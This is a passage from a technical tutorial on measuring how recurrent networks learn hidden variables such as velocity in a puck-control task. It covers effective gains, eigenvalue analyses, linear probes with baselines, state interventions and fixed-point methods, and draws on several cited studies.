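However, the networks did not need belief-like activity to predict reward. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, although their states encoded the 25-part belief much less well. Larger networks came closer to the belief than the task required. Hennig and colleagues also tested networks in which they left the recurrent weights random and trained only the output. With suitable starting weights, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear readout could also recover the beliefs from their states.

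Trained networks differed from untrained ones most reliably in how their activity changed over time. A correct belief returns to "waiting for the next odor" within a fixed time after each event. When some rewards never come, it should return shortly after the last moment a reward could arrive, which is 14 time steps after the odor. After a reward, it should take about 10 steps. Hennig and colleagues measured how long each network took to return to its resting state after each event. Every trained network took longer after an odor than after a reward, as a correct belief would. Untrained networks did not show this pattern reliably, even when a probe could read the beliefs from them.

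A comparable test for the puck would be to disturb the velocity signal and see whether it recovers in one step, as in the exact-velocity controller, or fades at a rate unrelated to the puck.

In another task, reward size stayed constant within blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer whether the current block had small or large rewards. Its activity settled into a different state for each type of block. The two states stayed distinct for at least as long as the longest wait in training, which made them look like permanent resting states. If no event occurred for long enough, however, activity in both eventually decayed to a single resting state.

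Predicting observations instead of reward can also produce belief-like states. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and Piot, 2018) trained networks to predict future images in simulated environments, including a 3D maze, and tested what they encoded about the agent's position. The networks encoded both the state and the uncertainty about it. In visually complex environments, one family of methods needed to predict several steps ahead and take the agent's actions into account.

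*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* combines the two kinds of learning in a model of the brain. A recurrent network representing the cortex learns to predict observations, and through this learns to infer which option currently brings reward. A separate component representing the basal ganglia learns values and actions from reward. The model reproduces the animals' pattern of repeating or changing their choices, which shows that this division is possible. However, a network trained on reward alone might reproduce the pattern too.

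### How the hidden variables differ

These experiments hide quantities that make different demands on memory.

| Hidden variable | Example | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Puck, pendulum | Compare recent positions and allow for recent pushes |
| Pole length | Cart and pole | Compare pushes with the motion they cause |
| Phase of an oscillation | Cursor tracking | Separate the target's components and carry each one forward |
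| Location | Mountain Hike | Add up movements and correct the total with ambiguous readings |
| Remembered cue | T-maze | Preserve one observation until it is needed |

A network needs only a short memory to represent velocity, since it can recompute velocity from new positions at every step. A cue that appears only once must be stored for as long as it is needed. If a linear memory is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, only 0.5 percent of the cue remains after 50 steps, compared with 61 percent if the factor is 0.99. A frozen network can therefore recall a cue for hundreds of steps only if its starting weights already make its memory fade slowly or not at all.

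Heess and colleagues found the same difference between agents with and without memory in tasks that required remembering a cue. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target whose position appeared only in the first of 80 observations. In another, a gripper had to carry an object back to where its hand had started. Recurrent agents solved both tasks. Agents without memory still picked up the object but carried it to a default position.

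Forgetting also has different consequences in the T-maze. Ger and Barak's explanation of the plateau depends on errors that grow throughout an episode, as the puck's swings do. In the T-maze, an agent that forgets the cue can still walk to the junction and guess, finding the treasure half the time. A wrong guess leads to one wrong turn and does not affect later inputs. If a network's progress stalls on such a task, the cause must be something else, such as the difficulty of passing a gradient back from the junction to the first observation.

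## How to track the representation during training

If a training run has saved several hundred checkpoints of a puck network, a researcher can compute the same measures at each one and plot them against training time. The results are comparable only if the researcher uses the same test for every checkpoint. The test must also move the puck so that its position and velocity are not proportional to each other.

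### The test episodes

The researcher draws a few hundred starting states, with positions and velocities between −2 and 2 as in training, and reuses them at every checkpoint. The network runs two 50-step episodes from each state. In the first, it steers the puck without disturbance, so the loss can be compared with the training loss. In the second, random kicks between −2 and 2 change the puck's velocity at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the researcher uses the data for the gain estimate and the probe.

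Both fits should exclude step 0 and the four kick steps, because the position at those steps does not yet reflect the new velocity.

Checkpoint spacing matters during Stage 2, when the gains zigzag from one update to the next. Saving every tenth update could sample the zigzag at the same phase each time and hide it. Saving a few sets of consecutive checkpoints avoids this.

### Early and late loss

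Ger and Barak split each episode's loss into an early and a late part. Early loss should fall in Stage 1, when the network starts pulling the puck toward the mark. Late loss is high when the puck's swings grow, so it should fall most as the network learns to brake. In an unstable loop, late loss grows exponentially with episode length, so it is easier to read on a logarithmic scale.

The split shows when control improves but not how. Late loss approaches zero for any controller that brings the puck to rest, even one with a poor velocity estimate. It can also fall because the network pulls the puck more weakly, which makes the swings grow more slowly without any braking.

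### Two estimates of the gains

The regression described earlier gives the effective gain pair (k1, k2). In Ger and Barak's account, k1 should become positive in Stage 1 and k2 in Stage 2. Steps within an episode are not independent, so the usual standard errors are too small. Resampling whole episodes and repeating the regression gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. The researcher should also record how much of the variance in the pushes the two gains explain.

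An unstable checkpoint produces its largest positions late in the episode, and a least-squares fit gives those steps the most weight. If the network has hyperbolic-tangent units, the fit then mainly describes saturated units. Fitting only the steps on which position and velocity are both between −2 and 2 reduces this problem.

The eigenvalues of the coupled matrix P provide a second estimate without any episodes. For a dominant complex pair, λ and its mirror image, the formulas given earlier simplify to

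k1 = |λ − 1|²

k2 = 2·(1 − Re λ)

Ger and Barak obtain the gains from the corresponding eigenvector. Their printed equations omit a minus sign and multiply the eigenvector's real and imaginary parts separately by the complex number λ − 1. The formulas above correct both errors and can be used to repeat the calculation.

In a rank-one network, the three roots of the cubic add up to σ_vu + 2, so the recovered velocity gain is also

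k2 = λ₃ − σ_vu

where λ₃ is the real root. During Stage 2 the two terms on the right are nearly equal, which is why Ger and Barak can approximate one by the other. Their small difference is the network's braking, so a researcher who replaces λ₃ with σ_vu in this formula would miss it.

The eigenvector estimate matches the regression in Stage 2 but diverges from it in Stage 3. This happens because the estimate describes only the dominant pair, while the regression averages over all the motion in the test. Once λ₃ has grown, that motion includes the third mode, whose pushes need not follow the pair's gains.

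Network B, the hand-built controller that uses the outdated velocity, has a real eigenvalue of 0.76. When only this mode is active and the puck is at position 1, the velocity is −0.24 and the network pushes with +0.06, which slightly slows the puck's approach. The gains recovered from the network's complex pair would predict a push of −0.24. No pair of gains fits both kinds of motion, so the regression gives a compromise that depends on the kicks. The gap between the regression gains and those recovered from the complex pair is worth plotting, because a growing gap is a sign of a third mode.

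### The eigenvalues of P and W

The spectral radius of P should cross 1 at the end of Stage 2. For small gains, this happens when k2 overtakes k1, which is when braking becomes strong enough for stability. Some braking must therefore be present before the crossing. Friction would make the crossing happen earlier, even if the network were the same.

In the rank-one analysis, the outlier eigenvalue of W equals σ_vu, the weight on the last push. This eigenvalue stays small in Stage 2, so it should change late in training, and it can stay at zero even in a network that brakes well. The largest singular value of W detects new recurrent weights that an eigenvalue plot misses, but it does not show whether those weights affect the push.

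### Baselines for the velocity probe

The researcher fits a linear probe to the network state on half of the kicked episodes and scores it on the other half. Without noise, the probe can score perfectly even before training, so the researcher should also score it with independent noise added to each unit's activity. The report should include scores for noise of a fixed size and for noise that is a fixed fraction of the typical activity, because the score under fixed-size noise would rise if all the activities grew, even if their pattern stayed the same.

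A probe score needs at least three comparisons:

1. A probe that receives only the current position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same kind of control for an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, fitting baseline probes to the raw observation to check how much the probes could work out for themselves.
2. A probe that receives the last two positions. A network state that does no better may hold only a copy of recent inputs.
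3. A probe on the untrained network, given the positions that the puck passed through under the checkpoint being tested.

An untrained recurrent network is a strong baseline. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents with frozen random recurrent units earned 92 to 95 percent of the fully trained agents' return, averaged over seven robot-control settings that hid either velocities or positions. Both kinds of agent were recurrent, so the comparison does not show how much return a memoryless agent would have earned.

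The untrained network can be tested on recorded positions because its weak recurrence makes old activity fade. But in network C, the exact-velocity controller, positions recorded under another controller would make activity grow without limit, so the network under test has to steer its own puck.

### Shifting the encoded velocity

To test whether the network uses the decoded velocity, the researcher changes the network state and watches the push. Let **a** be the probe's weight vector for velocity and **p** the weight vector of a similar probe for position. Removing from **a** its component along **p** leaves a vector **d**. Adding

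δ·**d** / (**a**ᵀ**d**)

to the network state raises the decoded velocity by δ and leaves the decoded position unchanged. If the network uses the decoded velocity as its velocity signal, the push should change by about −k2·δ.

The test would be uninformative if the researcher shifted the network state along a more natural-looking direction, the fitted average change in h per unit of velocity with position held fixed. Because the output is a weighted sum of the activities, least squares guarantees that the immediate change in the push would equal −k2·δ. A shift along **d**, by contrast, can fail the test, as it does in the untrained network, where it changes the push by only about 0.01·δ, in either direction.

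*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) edited a network's activity to change what a probe decoded, then counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly. For the puck, the push is continuous, so the researcher can plot the change in push against δ and measure the slope. Random shifts of the same length provide a control. The researcher should also record the next few steps, because a velocity signal that the network recomputes from new positions should recover quickly.

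### Networks A, B and C

The table gives the measures for the three hand-built networks: A (position only), B (outdated velocity) and C (exact velocity). The networks are linear, so the values for the test described above can be calculated exactly. The loss comes from undisturbed episodes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, steps 1–25 | 33 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
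| Average loss, steps 26–50 | 100 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Gains from regression (k1, k2) | 0.05, 0 | 0.22, 0.54 | 0.62, 1.62 |
| Push variance explained by those gains | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Gains from eigenvalues (k1, k2) | 0.05, 0 | 0.42, 0.76 | 0.62, 1.62 |
| Spectral radius of P | 1.025 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Outlier eigenvalue of W | 0 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Largest singular value of W | 0 | 1 | 1.90 |
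| Velocity R², current position | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Velocity R², last two positions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Velocity R², network state | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Velocity R², network state with noise | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Velocity R², untrained network with noise | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Change in push when decoded velocity rises by 1 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.62 |

(Network C has no complex pair, so its eigenvalue-based gains use the two real eigenvalues 0.38 and 0.)

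Late loss, the spectral radius and the velocity gain all separate A from the other two networks, but the outlier eigenvalue of W does not. Late loss and the noisy probe do not separate B from C, but the intervention and the comparison with two positions do. B's memory holds only the previous position, so its probe scores the same as the two-position probe. C's memory also accounts for the last push, which cannot be inferred from two positions after a kick.

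A probe curve is hard to interpret by itself because the score also depends on how the puck moves. The same untrained, random network scores from 0.30 to 0.84, depending only on which controller moved the puck. Under network A the puck makes large swings, so even a faint trace of its previous position stands out against the noise. Better steering reduces the motion and makes the velocity harder to decode. The probe score could therefore fall during training even as the network's memory improves.

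### Nonlinear units

For small motions around the mark, a hyperbolic-tangent network without bias terms behaves like the linear network with the same weights, so P needs no change. Elsewhere, each unit responds less strongly to its input, with slope 1 − hᵢ², where hᵢ is the unit's new activity. Multiplying unit i's input weight and its row of W by this slope gives the local version of P. If every unit in network C had an activity of ±0.5, the slopes would be 0.75 and the spectral radius would rise from 0.38 to 0.86.

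Such a matrix describes stability only at a fixed point, where the system would stay if undisturbed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes the usual way of finding fixed points. With the input x held constant and F denoting the network's update, a program searches for network states that minimize

q(h) = ½·|F(h, x) − h|²

and the eigenvalues of the local matrix at each one give its stability. The survey reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. That makes the arrangement a useful thing to compare across training runs.

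The search also accepts states where the network moves slowly but doesn't stop, so the number of fixed points it finds can depend on the cutoff. *JEDI* (2026), which infers dynamics from recorded activity, used a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. A researcher comparing checkpoints should keep the cutoff constant relative to the network's normal speed and start every search from states that the network visits.

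Holding the input constant breaks the feedback loop, so the results can be misleading about stability. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) found that fragile walking controllers had more fixed points with unstable directions and balanced worse when told to stand in place. Network C would look fragile by this criterion because it is unstable at constant input, but it steadies the puck best of the three networks. For the puck task, the search for fixed points should cover position, velocity and network state together.

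Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, treat the network and environment as one system in this way. They run it once normally and once with a tiny disturbance, measure the factor by which the gap between the runs changes at each step, and average the logarithms of these factors. In mazes and video games, the average was positive for randomly initialized networks and negative for fully trained ones, so training had made the combined system return to its path after a disturbance.

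For a linear puck network, this average approaches the logarithm of the spectral radius of P, which is 0.02 for A, −0.21 for B and −0.96 for C. The average extends the stability test to large motions and to controllers that vary over time, such as the odd-even controller, whose steps look unstable when taken separately. The gap has to be rescaled as the runs proceed, because it can otherwise become too small to measure. Under network C, a gap of 10⁻⁶ would shrink to the size of rounding errors in about 24 steps.

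### A pendulum network followed through training

In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) applied several of these methods during training. Their networks had 64 recurrent hyperbolic-tangent units and learned to balance a pendulum upright by reinforcement learning. Training lasted 100 updates of 1,024 simulation steps each. Some networks received only the pendulum's angle, while others also received its angular velocity.

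At several points in training, they plotted the torque against angle and angular velocity. This plot is a nonlinear counterpart of the effective gain. The boundary between positive and negative torques became sharper during training in both groups, and it was sharper in the networks that received the angular velocity than in those that did not.

In the angle-only networks, the two largest components of activity came to form a ring, matching the circular variable the networks received. A stable fixed point associated with the upright pendulum appeared first and moved toward the network state for the goal angle. An unstable fixed point associated with the hanging pendulum appeared later. The real pendulum has the opposite stability, since it falls from the upright position and settles when hanging. Across five training runs, reward was higher when the stable fixed point was closer to its final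 position.

Huang and colleagues also converted eigenvalues into integration times,

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

which is the number of steps over which an activity pattern shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. The five longest times first increased during training and then decreased. Huang and colleagues call this "explore then compress" and suggest that the networks first gathered information over longer periods and later kept only what the task required.

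The ring and the long integration time are weak evidence about velocity. The ring represents the angle, which the networks received, and velocity could lie in smaller components that the plot leaves out. Estimating velocity doesn't require a long integration time, since one remembered angle is nearly enough. The torque plots are more informative, because a network that receives only the angle needs memory to make its torque depend on velocity. The formula for τ has to exclude unstable eigenvalues. For network C's recurrent eigenvalue of −1.618, it would give about 2 steps, even though the activity grows rather than decays.

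### A task in which speed is an input

The September 2026 study *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* reverses the roles of position and velocity from the puck task. An agent on a linear track received its speed and had to stop in a reward zone, which was unmarked on half the trials. On those trials, the agent had to track its location by adding up its speeds.

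Speed was represented throughout training, although its rank among the principal components changed. The two largest components developed a loop that mapped onto locations along the track. A velocity probe needs the same contrast between an input and a hidden variable. The input is decodable from the start, so only growth in the representation of the hidden variable is evidence of learning. The researchers computed the principal components separately at each training stage, so a given component number does not refer to the same direction throughout.

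They then tested whether the trained network used the loop. When they held the first two components at values for locations far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere. When they used values for locations at the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. The intervention lasted through the trial, so the network could not correct it at the next step, as it could have after a single shift.

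The share of variance a component explained was a poor guide to its importance. The sixth component explained 4.1 percent of the variance in activity, but holding it at zero cut reward on unmarked trials by 93 percent. Activity stayed within its normal range, so the network did not fail simply because it was forced into unfamiliar states. The first four components were enough to track location, though with worse behavior. Full performance required 15 components, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. A velocity signal found in the puck network should likewise be tested with kicks larger and smaller than those used to fit the probe.

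### Dating the emergence when measures disagree

The measures can give different dates because the velocity gain shows when output starts to depend on velocity, while the spectral radius shows when that dependence is strong enough to stabilize the puck. For example, a linear rank-one checkpoint with σ_zm = −0.05, σ_vu = 0 and a memory effect μ of 0.01 already brakes, with a velocity gain of about 0.01, but the puck's swings still grow by 1.5 percent per step. The spectral radius therefore gives a later date than the gain.

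The random starting weights also produce a gain of about 0.01 by chance, so the researcher should measure the spread of k2 across many untrained networks and count a rise only when it exceeds that spread. At a position overlap of −0.05, μ needs to reach only about 0.025 for stability, so a strict threshold could put the start of braking almost at the stability crossing. Plotting each network's change from its own starting value makes an earlier rise easier to see. Because of the zigzag, a threshold should count as crossed only if the measure stays above it at later checkpoints.

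If the noisy probe beats all its baselines while the gain stays flat, the velocity is available but the output does not yet depend on it. If the regression gives a positive k2 but two runs that reach the same position at different velocities produce the same push, the gain is spurious, as with the odd-even controller. If the two runs produce different pushes but shifting the network state along the probe direction does not change the push, the output depends on velocity through activity that the probe has missed. In that case the date is still valid, but the probe has not located the representation.

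In Stage 3, k2 can also rise because all the output weights grow, even if the memory is unchanged. Scaling up all the output weights together in a network with small gains does not change the ratio k2/k1, so this ratio helps to distinguish stronger pushing from a change in how the network combines positions. The best single date for when the network begins to use velocity is the first checkpoint from which the two-run difference stays larger than in untrained networks and has the sign of a brake. The dates given by the probe and the spectral radius can be reported separately, each with its spread across training runs.
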